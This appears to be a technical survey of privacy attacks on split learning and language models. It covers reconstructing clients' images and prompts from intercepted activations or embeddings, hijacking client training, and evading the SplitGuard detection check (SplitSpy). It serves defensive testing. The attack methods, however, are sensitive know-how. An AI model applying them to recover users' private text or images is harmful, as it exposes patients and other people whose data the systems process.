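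The most direct check is to run the same search three times, changing only the network it runs through. The next table gives the SSIM from He and colleagues' results for a search through the real client half, a copy trained on input-activation pairs, and a shadow model trained only on labels, with the same data and architecture as the original.

| Cut | Real client half | Copy trained on pairs | Shadow model trained on labels |
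|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1st conv. layer | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.742 |
| MNIST, 2nd conv. layer and ReLU | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.498 |
| CIFAR-10, 1st conv. layer | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, 4th conv. layer and ReLU | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, 6th conv. layer and ReLU | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.042 |

After the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, the attack scores 0.694 with the real client half and 0.175 with the shadow model, so the activations contain a recognisable picture but the shadow model has failed to imitate the client half. The copy trained on pairs scores 0.689, so the query-free attacker lacks a training signal as informative as the pairs. A developer who reported only the 0.175 would be describing protection that an attacker could defeat with the weights or enough queries.

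After the sixth layer, all three scores are low, but the inverse network did better there than any of these searches. A developer therefore has to compare the query-free result with that of the best full-access attack.

The developer can also measure the imitation directly by feeding new images to both networks and comparing their outputs:

E = Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − f1(xᵢ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖f1(xᵢ) − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the client half's average output. A perfect imitation scores 0, and a network that always outputs the average scores 1. If E is close to 1 or above it and the white-box attack succeeds, the shadow model is the likely cause of the poor pictures. If E is small and the pictures are still poor, the problem is more likely to be the search or the activations. A large E can overstate the failure when the errors lie in numbers that matter little for the inversion, so the developer should look at E together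 with the pictures.

Another check needs no access to the client half. The tester runs known images through g, then tries to recover them from g's outputs. If this fails, the search doesn't work even with a perfect imitation, since g itself produced the outputs, and the result on real activations is weak evidence about users' privacy. If it succeeds but the search recovers only poor images from users' activations, g probably differs from the client half in ways that matter. The server's operator can also use this check to decide whether to keep improving g.

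The same problem affects advice in the 2019 paper. He and colleagues ran the query-free attack on the MNIST network at every possible cut and found that the reconstructed pictures became much worse once the client ran the first fully connected layer. They recommended keeping at least one such layer on the client, reasoning plausibly that a fully connected layer mixes values from the whole picture and usually outputs fewer numbers than it receives. But a deeper client half is also harder to imitate, so the pictures may be worse partly because the shadow model is worse. Before relying on the advice, a developer would have to repeat the experiment with the real weights and with an inverse network trained on pairs.

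## Testing during training: matching the client's activations

In split learning, the server can't query the client half, but it has more information than the server of a finished model. It receives activations for every training image many times. Zhu and colleagues trained for 20,000 batches of 128 images, so the server received 2.56 million sets of activations. The server can also save a copy of its own half after every batch, and in the simplest arrangement it has the labels.

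A server with the labels learns nothing new from the gradient at the cut, because it computes that gradient itself from the activations, the labels and f2. In the U-shaped arrangement, the client sends back a gradient from its final layers, and this gradient carries information about the hidden labels.

The client is also harder to imitate during training, because a shadow model that matches the client half early on may no longer match it a thousand batches later. The attacker can keep updating its shadow model, or attack only the activations from the end of training.

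### PCAT: learning from every version of the server half

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) trains its shadow model, called a pseudo-client, with the same loss as the 2019 query-free attack. The server half still learns only from the client's data, so training looks normal to the client.

The new approach trains the shadow model alongside the client instead of waiting for the final f2. After each batch, the shadow model takes one training step against the current version of f2. This helps, probably because the versions differ, so activations that happen to work with the final one may not have worked with earlier ones.

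Gao and Zhang tested this on MNIST with a small network split after its second layer and ten auxiliary images, one per digit. A complete network trained on those ten images classified 51.33% of test images correctly. A shadow model trained through the final f2 reached 83.05%. One trained alongside the client reached 90.7%, and its activations were also closer to the client's.

Two refinements improve the imitation. The server picks auxiliary images with the same labels as the client's current batch, so that both sets of images push the network in similar directions. It also waits before starting, because f2 is unstable at first. Skipping the first 100 batches raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05% in one MNIST test.

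To reconstruct images, the server trains an inverse network on the shadow model's activations for the auxiliary images. It applies this network to the client's activations to get a rough image, then adjusts that image until the shadow model's activations for it match the ones the client sent.

PCAT therefore trains the shadow model without the client's activations. Gao and Zhang present this as an advantage, since the imitation still works if the client disguises its activations. But it also leaves out the most direct evidence of what the client half does. Most of their figures show the shadow model's classification accuracy, which is a poor predictor of how well inversion works.

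### SDAR: making the activations indistinguishable

Zhu and colleagues independently tried nearly the same design and found that it failed on a harder target. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier made of nine blocks, and tested cuts after the fourth to seventh blocks. At the deepest cut, split level 7, the client runs 15 of the 20 layers.

The first version of the attack trained a shadow model g through f2, and a decoder r to turn g's activations back into images. It passed the usual checks, since the loss through f2 fell about as low on the auxiliary images as the real model's loss did on the private ones, and r reconstructed the auxiliary images accurately. But r produced poor images from the client's activations, and these did not improve with training.

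Zhu and colleagues blame overfitting and differences between the private and auxiliary data. Yet both sets came from CIFAR-10, so their distributions should have been very similar. The weakness of the loss probably matters at least as much, because many different sets of activations lead f2 to the correct label. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* illustrates this with three face classifiers trained identically except for their random starting weights. Maps of the image regions that influenced each classifier differ clearly.

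SDAR, the improved attack, adds a discriminator d₁, a network that tries to tell the client's activations from the shadow model's. Its output is the probability that a set of activations came from the client, and it learns by minimising

−log d₁(f1(x)) − log(1 − d₁(g(x′)))

where x is a private image and x′ an auxiliary one. The server never sees x, but it doesn't need to, because it has f1(x). The shadow model minimises

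CrossEntropy(f2(g(x′)), y′) − λ₁ log d₁(g(x′))

where y′ is the label of x′. The first term is the old loss. The second is large when d₁ recognises the shadow model's activations as fakes, so g has to produce activations that look like the client's. Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02. When d₁ can only guess, its output is 0.5 and the second term is about 0.014, which is small enough not to drown out the first.

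The decoder gets a discriminator of its own, d₂, which tries to tell its reconstructions from real auxiliary images. The decoder minimises

‖r(g(x′)) − x′‖² − λ₂ log d₂(r(f1(x)))

with λ₂ set to 0.00001. The first term needs the original image, so the server can compute it only for auxiliary images. The second applies to reconstructions of private images and rewards the decoder when they look real. Both discriminators and the decoder also receive the labels.

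Removing the parts one at a time shows which ones matter. The table gives the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 at split level 7, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Version of the attack | Error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| No labels for the decoder and discriminators | 0.0229 |
| No discriminator for the pictures | 0.0234 |
| No discriminator for the activations | 0.0579 |
| Neither discriminator | 0.0607 |

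Nearly all the improvement comes from matching activations. Without d₁, the error is close to 0.063, the error for a picture of a single shade. A developer who ran only the simpler attack would have concluded that the client half revealed almost nothing.

The next table compares SDAR with PCAT and UnSplit, the attack that estimates the image and the weights together. The last column shows SDAR's results on PlainNet-20, which is ResNet-20 without its shortcut connections, which carry information past some layers.

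| Blocks on the client | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit | SDAR on PlainNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 | 0.0144 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 | 0.0217 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 | 0.0260 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 | 0.0350 |

At level 7, SDAR's error is 63% lower than PCAT's, and UnSplit does no better than a plain grey picture. The paper's abstract reports an error below 0.025 at this level, which holds for ResNet-20 when the server knows the architecture. The error was 0.0258 with a shadow model of a different architecture, and 0.0350 on PlainNet-20.

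An error of 0.0212 means the typical pixel is off by about 37 levels out of 255. The printed reconstructions are recognisable but blurry. Some of the error may come from SDAR's imperfect imitation of the client's half of the network, and some from information that the client's half discards. Comparing SDAR's error with that of an inverse network trained on real pairs of inputs and client activations would show how much comes from each.

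The width of the client half matters as well as its depth. Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters in each layer and found that wider networks were generally easier to attack, because they send more numbers per image. They point out that PCAT's original CIFAR-10 test used a network with up to 512 filters per layer and at most four convolutional layers on the client, while ResNet-20 has 16 to 64 filters per layer. A result from one network is therefore weak evidence about another with the same number of client layers.

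SDAR needs far less computing time than UnSplit, which took almost two hours for a single batch. At level 7, SDAR took 0.174 seconds per batch on half of a data-centre graphics card, including the normal training, so all 20,000 batches would take about an hour.

### When the client keeps the labels

In the U-shaped arrangement, the server has neither the labels nor the final layers, so it can't compute the loss through f2 alone. SDAR adds a second shadow model for the final layers and trains both shadow models together on auxiliary images. The second one easily overfits, so the server replaces 10–40% of the auxiliary labels with random ones so that memorising labels doesn't help.

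On CIFAR-10 at level 7, the image error rose only slightly, from 0.0212 to 0.0247. The server could also guess the hidden labels by running the client's activations through f2 and the second shadow model, and 98.71% of its guesses were correct. With PCAT, 15.45% were correct, where chance is 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, label accuracy was 73.83% with SDAR and 2.32% with PCAT.

Gao and Zhang had reported over 93% for PCAT on CIFAR-10 labels. They used a different network with a shallower cut and gave the server 250 images per class from the client's own training set, so the two results don't contradict each other.

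The SDAR results for this arrangement may be slightly optimistic because Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset and network and reported the best. A real server could also try several settings, but without the original images it would have to judge the reconstructions by eye.

### FORA: using the activations alone

Zhu and colleagues left open whether a passive attack could succeed with unlabeled auxiliary images. FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, succeeds without labels by dropping the loss through f2. It trains the shadow model only to produce activations with the same distribution as the client's, and measures the match in two ways.

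One is a discriminator like SDAR's. The other is a kernel distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of activations directly. A kernel k(u, v) is a measure of similarity, such as one that equals 1 when u and v are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If u and u′ are activations from the shadow model, and v and v′ are activations from the client, the squared distance is

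E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

The first two terms are the average similarities within each collection, and the third subtracts the average similarity between them. If the collections have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. FORA combines several kernels to detect both coarse and fine differences.

The server trains the shadow model throughout split learning. Afterwards it trains an inverse network on the shadow model's activations for the auxiliary images, and applies this network to activations it saved from the end of training.

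In the tests, the server had no information about the client's architecture and no images from the client's dataset. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the auxiliary data was 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10. For a network that detects smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the auxiliary data was 10,000 faces from another collection, FFHQ. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

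| Private data | Split point | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 11.03 | 22.10 | 25.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10.48 | 17.29 | 22.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 11.14 | 13.18 | 18.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 8.62 | 11.08 | 10.45 |
| CelebA | 1 | 9.26 | 13.45 | 17.72 |
| CelebA | 2 | 8.70 | 12.05 | 17.11 |
| CelebA | 3 | 10.66 | 11.63 | 14.19 |
| CelebA | 4 | 7.94 | 10.60 | 13.00 |

At the second split point on CelebA, FORA scored 17.11 dB, PCAT 12.05 and UnSplit 8.70. Ratios of decibels mean little, so the paper's claim that FORA was 1.42 times as good as PCAT, which comes from dividing their scores, is not a useful comparison. PCAT's squared error was about 3.2 times FORA's, and UnSplit's was about 7 times FORA's. The typical pixel was off by about 36 levels for FORA, 64 for PCAT and 94 for UnSplit.

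PCAT had the better data in this comparison. It received 10% of the private CelebA training set, about 16,000 photographs, while FORA had fewer faces, all from elsewhere. FORA probably led because its shadow model imitated the client more closely. The cosine similarity between the shadow model's activations and the client's, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.778 for FORA and 0.480 for PCAT.

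FORA failed at the deepest CIFAR-10 cut. Its reconstructions scored 10.45 dB, below the roughly 12 dB that a blank grey rectangle scores, and their SSIM was 0.030. SDAR did better than a grey rectangle at a deep cut on CIFAR-10, but it used a different network, auxiliary images from the same dataset, and labels. These results don't show which of those differences explain SDAR's better score.

The distribution of the activations doesn't in general determine the client half, as the example with two numbers showed, and FORA has no labels to rule out wrong answers. It still works at most of the cuts, probably because photographs are full of regularities and the early layers of image networks keep much of the picture's layout. Where it fails, the shadow model may have matched the distribution in the wrong way or not matched it. A developer can tell which by checking both the imitation error E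 and the distance between the two distributions.

The paper tests FORA only on split learning, but the attack's loss doesn't require the model to still be in training. An attacker who intercepts a finished model's activations could use FORA even without f2. A developer of a deployed system should therefore run both FORA and the 2019 attack.

### What each attack needs

| | PCAT | SDAR | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|
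| Server half | Every version during training | Every version during training | Not needed |
| Client's activations | Only for reconstruction | For imitation and reconstruction | For imitation and reconstruction |
| Auxiliary images | Labelled | Labelled | Unlabelled |
| Labels of the private images | Helpful | Helpful | Not used |
| Client's architecture | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Auxiliary data in the main tests | Often part of the private set | Separate images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |

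Researchers disagree about the last row. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* says that PCAT requires part of the private data. Gao and Zhang assume only a small public dataset for the same task, although in many of their tests they took it from the client's training set. They also tried separate CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the imitation got worse as the images became less like the private ones. Zhu and colleagues ran PCAT with no private images at all. Private data therefore appears to help PCAT without being necessary.

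Knowing the client's architecture matters less for these attacks than it did for the 2019 attack. When the shadow model lacked the client's shortcut connections, SDAR's error rose from 0.0084 to 0.0103 with four blocks on the client and from 0.0212 to 0.0258 with seven. FORA scored about the same with three different types of shadow model. PCAT lost little accuracy when its shadow model was more complex than the client's model, but a much simpler one reduced its accuracy on MNIST from 97.17% to 73.60%. A tester who doesn't want to assume the server knows the architecture should choose a shadow model that is too large rather than too small.

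### Less auxiliary data, and different data

Both SDAR and FORA still work with far less auxiliary data. The kind of data can matter more than the amount. The table shows how many decibels of PSNR each attack lost when the auxiliary data got worse. SDAR's figures are converted from its mean squared errors. SDAR was tested at level 7 and FORA at the second split point.

| Attack | Private data | Change in the auxiliary data | Loss (dB) |
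|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR | CIFAR-10 | From as many images as the client has to 5% as many | 1.5 |
| SDAR | CIFAR-100 | 10 of the 100 classes removed | 1.7 |
| FORA | CIFAR-10 | Images from CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10 | 0.6 |
| FORA | CIFAR-10 | All living things removed from the CINIC-10 images | 1.8 |
| FORA | CIFAR-10 | All non-living things removed from the CINIC-10 images | 3.8 |
| FORA | CelebA | Faces from FFHQ instead of CelebA | 4.4 |

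Halving FORA's auxiliary data barely changed its results. With a fifth of the original data (1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CelebA), the reconstructions lost some detail but kept their outlines. A server's operator could collect that many public photographs in a few hours.

Switching to another collection of faces reduced reconstruction quality the most. With CelebA faces as auxiliary data, FORA reached 21.55 dB and an SSIM of 0.777, compared with 17.11 dB and 0.476 with FFHQ faces. The paper suggests that the two collections differ in how they sample and align faces. If so, an operator who knew how the client crops its images could crop the auxiliary images to match and recover some of the lost quality. The same may be true of medical scans from different hospitals. A tester should prepare the auxiliary images in the same way as the client's before concluding that the private data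 is too unusual to attack.

PCAT can reconstruct images from classes missing from the server's data. Gao and Zhang removed every 3 from the server's MNIST images and every deer from its CIFAR-10 images, and PCAT still reconstructed the client's 3s and deer when the client ran one layer. The inverse network seems to learn how the client half represents edges and colours, which images of other classes also contain.

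PCAT and SDAR, however, cannot use labelled pictures from extra classes, because they train the shadow model through f2, which has outputs only for the client's classes. FORA does not have this restriction.

Imitation is also harder when several clients have different data. When ten clients took turns, each with 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, SDAR's error rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419. But the server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect separate auxiliary data for each one.

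### Feature-space hijacking and how clients detect it

SDAR and FORA adjust a shadow model to resemble the client half. Feature-space hijacking, which Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi proposed in 2021, instead changes the client half until it resembles a network that the server already knows how to invert.

Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose*, describe how it works. The server trains an encoder and a decoder on public images, so that the decoder can turn the encoder's outputs back into pictures. It also trains a discriminator d to tell the encoder's outputs from the client's activations. Then, instead of the gradient for the classification task, it sends the client the gradient of

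log(1 − d(f1(x)))

This loss is lowest when d mistakes the client's activations for the encoder's. The client follows the gradient as usual, so its half of the network gradually becomes a copy of the encoder. The server then runs the client's activations through its decoder. The attack needs no labels, and knowing the client's architecture helps but isn't necessary.

Controlling the client half gives this attack an advantage, but a smaller one than before. Zhu and colleagues found its pictures only slightly better than SDAR's at level 7. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, the attack's pictures were about as good as FORA's at a shallower cut and sometimes had the wrong colours. The attack also visibly harms the client's training, since the client's half is no longer learning to classify and the loss on the real task falls much more slowly.

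The first effective defence, SplitGuard, has the client occasionally send images with false labels. An honest server returns unusual gradients for these because the labels don't fit, while a hijacking server ignores the labels and returns its usual gradients. The false labels also slightly damage honest training, because the server can't distinguish them from real ones.

Fu and colleagues showed how a server can evade this check. Their attack, SplitSpy, keeps an honest copy of the classifier and uses it to find the images whose labels fit worst. It returns honest gradients for those images and hijacking gradients for the rest. On CIFAR-10, SplitGuard cut the SSIM of ordinary hijacking to 0.086, while SplitSpy scored about 0.66, as good as hijacking with no defence.

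They then designed a check that sends nothing false. The client sorts the gradients it receives by label and computes

G = (average cosine similarity for the same label) − (average cosine similarity for different labels)

In honest training, two pictures of cats tend to produce similar gradients, while a picture of a cat and one of a lorry tend to produce less similar ones, so G is clearly positive. The hijacking loss doesn't use labels, so G should be near zero during hijacking. The check also measures how much the two ranges of similarities overlap and how steadily the averages change, because hijacking tends to be less stable. It combines these into one score and stops training if the score is too low.

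Fu and colleagues' proof that G is zero under hijacking holds only approximately, because the gradient depends on the picture even without labels, and pictures of cats look more like each other than like pictures of lorries. The evidence for the check is therefore mainly experimental. Fu and colleagues report that it caught ordinary hijacking, SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. In the tests in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, it also stopped hijacking on CIFAR-10 before the server could reconstruct good pictures.

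The check needs a classification task and enough training for the labels to affect the gradients. Fu and colleagues started it at the 50th batch and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* at the 450th, so a client should treat the earlier batches as unprotected.

A clean result is no evidence against PCAT, SDAR or FORA, because their servers return exactly the gradients that honest training requires. Khan and Michalas (2025) write in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that, in general, active attacks give the attacker more control but passive ones are harder to detect. For a server that can run SDAR, hijacking adds a risk of discovery for a modest gain in quality.

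### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys show that work on both lines of attack continues. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* lists an improved version of PCAT and a passive attack called MAERA, neither of which needs the client's architecture or weights. MAERA avoids the problem of a changing client half by attacking after training has converged, when that half is almost fixed. *LightSplit*, a 2026 defence, treats SDAR as the passive attack that now matches hijacking, which slightly overstates what Zhu and colleagues found.

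Much of the newest work concerns language models, where the server may hardly need to imitate the client. Clients usually start from a published model and train it further, so the server has a copy of the starting weights. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that further training changes the weights so little that the server can still use its copy even if the client keeps the new weights secret. It also describes BiSR, an attack that inverts the activations and looks for text that would have produced the observed gradients, which PCAT, SDAR and FORA do not use.

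An image system that starts from a public encoder could have the same weakness, so it is also worth trying SDAR and FORA with a shadow model that starts from the public weights.

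## Testing language models and text embeddings

A language model takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. The client uses an embedding table to convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers), runs the vectors through the model's first few blocks, and sends the server the resulting activations, one vector per token. Papers on language models usually call these activations hidden states.

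An attacker who reconstructs a photograph has to estimate every pixel, and small errors remain in the image. With text, the attacker's estimate only has to be closer to the correct token than to any other. A slightly wrong estimate still gives the right word, so the attacker can recover a patient's question verbatim.

The server is also more likely to know the client half, because few organisations train a language model from scratch. If the client's blocks come from a published model, forbidding the server to query the client achieves nothing. For example, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that turns a single hidden state of 2,048 numbers back into an approximate prompt. To train it, the researchers ran prompts from public datasets through the public model offline and recorded the resulting states, so the victim's device never had to process text they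 had chosen.

### Searching for the prompt with known weights

ActInv, the attack in *What Does the Server See?*, assumes that the server has the whole model, including the embedding table. It can't simply try every prompt, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Instead it searches over vectors, which it can adjust gradually:

ĥ* = argmin over ĥ of Dist(f1(ĥ), z)

Here ĥ holds one vector for each token of the prompt, and f1 stands for the client's blocks without the table lookup. The attacker starts with the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, runs them through its copy of f1, and compares the result with the activations z it received. Dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. The attacker then adjusts all the vectors at once to reduce the distance, and repeats this 2,000 times. Finally, it replaces each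 vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table:

x̂ⱼ = argmin over v of Dist(ĥ*ⱼ, eᵥ)

where eᵥ is the table's vector for token v. This is much like the white-box search for images from 2019, except that it has no smoothness penalty. The embedding table takes over that role, because it restricts the answer to real tokens.

The researchers tested ActInv on AlpacaEval, a set of general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of patient-doctor conversations averaging 112 tokens. The client ran the first five blocks. Precision is the percentage of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the percentage of original tokens that the attack recovered. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, and is 1 for a perfect match.

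| Model | AlpacaEval precision | AlpacaEval recall | AlpacaEval ROUGE-L | iCliniq precision | iCliniq recall | iCliniq ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.83 | 98.54 | 0.96 | 99.81 | 98.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.91 | 99.31 | 0.98 | 99.82 | 99.28 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.95 | 99.49 | 0.99 | 99.90 | 99.47 | 0.99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.69 | 92.25 | 0.90 | 96.81 | 92.10 | 0.91 |
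| Falcon3-3B | 97.89 | 95.83 | 0.95 | 98.48 | 96.17 | 0.96 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.25 | 99.14 | 0.99 | 99.20 | 99.12 | 0.99 |

ActInv returns one token per position, so precision and recall would be equal if the researchers had compared the texts position by position. They probably counted distinct tokens or something similar, so ROUGE-L better measures whether ActInv recovered the sentence intact.

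Larger Falcon models leaked more than smaller ones. This could be because five blocks are a smaller share of a larger model, or because larger models usually send longer vectors.

The effect of the cut's position is harder to judge from the paper. The researchers moved the cut from two blocks to seven on Qwen3-0.6B, but the client also set the smallest half of its activations to zero, because the attack was otherwise too strong to show a difference. On AlpacaEval, recall fell from 98.89% after two blocks to 69.82% after seven, and ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.87. After five blocks, recall was 85.53%, compared with 98.54% when the client sent all its activations. Most of the loss at that depth therefore came from the zeroing, and moving the cut from two blocks to seven would probably protect a system without zeroing much less than these figures suggest.

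The paper also tries to explain why the search works so well. It measures how much a small error in a layer's output grows when traced back to the layer's input, and finds that activation functions barely amplify such errors. If low amplification explained the attack's success, removing a layer that amplifies errors should make the attack easier, so amplification and ROUGE-L after removal should rise together. The published correlations are negative, between −0.59 and −0.81, so this check doesn't support the explanation, though it may still be right.

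### Recovering tokens one at a time

SipIt, from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), recovers a prompt one token at a time instead of searching over whole prompts. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token. The attacker tries candidates until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats this for the next position. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a ten-token prompt takes at most about 500,000 tests.

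The paper proves that such models are almost surely injective, meaning that training has zero probability of reaching weights that give two different prompts the same hidden state. A language model's client half therefore keeps the whole prompt, at least if the client sends exact numbers, whereas an image network with ReLUs and pooling can permanently lose part of its input. An attacker who doesn't know f1 may still be unable to read the prompt. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the hidden states of two prompts are, so it leaves open what happens when the client rounds its activations or adds noise.

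*What Does the Server See?* compares ActInv with several other attacks on Qwen3-8B, using the average of precision and recall. ActInv scored 99.52%, an attack aided by a second language model scored 98.48%, and one that searches a restricted part of the embedding space scored 88.32%. ActInv was about as accurate as SipIt (99.65% against 99.69%) and about six times faster. But because SipIt was so slow, the researchers ran that comparison on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, or about four tokens each. ActInv took about seven minutes per full prompt on one consumer graphics card.

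Two other papers apply similar searches in different settings. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses gradients to recover text from a model's last-layer hidden states, one position at a time. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) attacks split models that take both pictures and text. It separates the two kinds of hidden state, makes a first reconstruction of the picture and the text, and then adjusts both until they produce the intercepted states when run through the model.

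### Queries without the weights

Some servers can query the client half without having its weights. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studied this case using Petals, a system where participants run different blocks of a large model on their own machines. Anyone can run both a client and a server, so an attacker can send prompts as a client and collect the activations as a server.

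Their attack relies on the fact that each hidden state depends mainly on its own token. When they changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the state at that word changed a lot and the later ones only slightly. They could therefore treat inversion as classification and train a small network to predict the token from each vector. About 200 examples of each token were enough. When the training text resembled the victims' prompts, the network predicted more than 90% of tokens correctly at every depth tested in four models.

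Rare words were the main weakness. Near the end of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 98% on Wikipedia text but only 61% on a set of questions, because about a quarter of the questions' tokens never occurred in its training data. Luo and colleagues fixed this by querying with random sequences that ended in each missing token, which took about 30 times as many queries. When they tested the improved classifier on invented private details such as names and dates, it recovered 92.1% of tokens after the first block of Llama-3.2 and 81.1% after the last.

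Another test gave the attacker no auxiliary text and let it query the client with each vocabulary entry only once. For GPT-2 that is about 50,000 tokens, or roughly 450 messages as long as those in iCliniq. Matching each hidden state to its nearest example identified 77% of tokens after the first block and 11% after the 29th. The full attack adds its confident guesses to the examples, trains a classifier on them, and uses a public language model to choose among five candidates for each remaining gap. It recovered more than half the tokens at early cuts but did poorly at late ones. Capping queries therefore gives little protection when the client runs only a few blocks, as it usually does.

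*What Does the Server See?* reports a score of only 43.08% for the same classifier attack, less than half of what Luo and colleagues found. The difference in models may explain the gap, but a classifier trained on too little text, or on the wrong kind, would also score badly. A tester should check how many of the victims' tokens occurred in the classifier's training data before treating such a low score as evidence of privacy.

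### Embeddings of whole texts

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search systems use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings, and companies often store them in databases run by someone else. In this setting, the encoder corresponds to the client half of a split network, and the database operator corresponds to the server. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* points out, a split model sends one vector per token, which gives the attacker much more information. Research on embeddings is still useful here because it has examined attackers with very little access to the encoder.

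The best-known attack with queries is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It guesses the text, has the encoder embed the guess, and passes this embedding and the target embedding to a trained network that corrects the wording. It then repeats the process with the corrected text. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, cite its recovery of 92% of 32-token texts. The attacker needs the encoder both to create training data and to check each guess. *Eguard* (2024), which proposes a defence, also assumes an attacker with unlimited queries. That assumption is realistic if the encoder is public or open to any paying customer.

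Huang and colleagues argue that a data breach often gives the attacker less than query access to the model. It might expose a database of embeddings along with the original text of a few documents. Their attack needs these matched pairs of texts and embeddings, 8,000 of them in most of the tests, although the paper's subtitle describes it as "without Model Queries".

The attack trains a surrogate encoder, which is a public encoder followed by a linear layer that converts its output. One loss term moves the surrogate's embedding of each leaked document towards the real embedding. Another preserves the similarities between documents, and a discriminator helps train the surrogate to make its embeddings of other texts resemble real ones. The attacker can then use the surrogate to create unlimited pairs of texts and embeddings, and train a decoder on them.

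With 8,000 leaked pairs from a set of Wikipedia-based questions and answers, this raised ROUGE-L on OpenAI's embeddings to 0.223, from 0.143 for a decoder trained only on those pairs, though most of the wording was still wrong. On the opening sentences of hospital notes, the attack recovered 98.8% of ages and 79.1% of diseases with only 4,000 pairs, compared with 7.8% and 19.4% for the simpler decoder. The notes in the paper's examples follow a common pattern, such as "this is a 78 year-old female with a history of", which probably helped. Judging the attack by its ROUGE-L on ordinary text would have badly understated the risk to these patients.

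*ALGEN* (2025) uses fewer leaked pairs. The attacker trains a decoder for its own encoder, then uses the pairs to learn how to convert the victim's embeddings into that encoder's format. With 1,000 pairs, ROUGE-L reached 0.458 for embeddings from T5 and more than 0.41 for those from two OpenAI models. The decoder scored only 0.542 on the attacker's own embeddings, so much of the remaining error came from the decoder, and a better one could improve the attack without more leaked data. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two papers used different texts.

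### Translating embeddings without any pairs

The weakest attacker has only the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. The attacker can then use existing inversion methods for the known encoder. The researchers conjecture that networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data arrange meanings in similar ways, even when their vectors look unrelated.

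Vec2vec converts both kinds of embedding into and out of a shared format. Discriminators push the translations to look like real embeddings from the target encoder, much as SDAR does with activations. Matching distributions alone can produce a wrong translation, as the example with two numbers showed, so vec2vec adds further constraints. An embedding must return unchanged when it is converted to the shared format and straight back, and when it is translated to the other encoder and back. Translation must also preserve the similarities between texts. In one test, removing this last constraint cut the share of embeddings matched to the correct text from 91% to zero.

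Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each encoder, made from different Wikipedia-based texts. They tested it by translating an embedding and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same text. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for five encoders, on text like the training data and on medical records. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings of the medical records.

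| Unknown encoder | Known encoder | Correct, similar text | Correct, medical records | Cosine similarity, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Granite | GTR | 99% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Granite | GTE | 95% | 8% | 0.85 |
| GTR | E5 | 84% | 1% | 0.82 |

GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, and their embeddings matched perfectly even without translation. The other pairs are harder and more informative tests. Translation worked well on familiar text but often failed on medical records. One translation had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 but almost no correct matches, while another had a similarity of 0.74 and 60% correct matches. Average similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether a translation has worked.

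The attack needs many embeddings from the unknown encoder. One translator matched 92% of texts correctly with a million embeddings, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A real attacker would have to pick the best run without knowing the correct translations.

In the strongest inversion test, a judging model classified the output as revealing information about 80% of 50 company emails, which is a loose standard. The attack reconstructed a subject line about trades on a particular date as a vague sentence about future transactions, though it included the recipient's first name. This shows what an email is about, but is much less exact than the near-verbatim prompts that ActInv recovers.

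### Client layers trained in private

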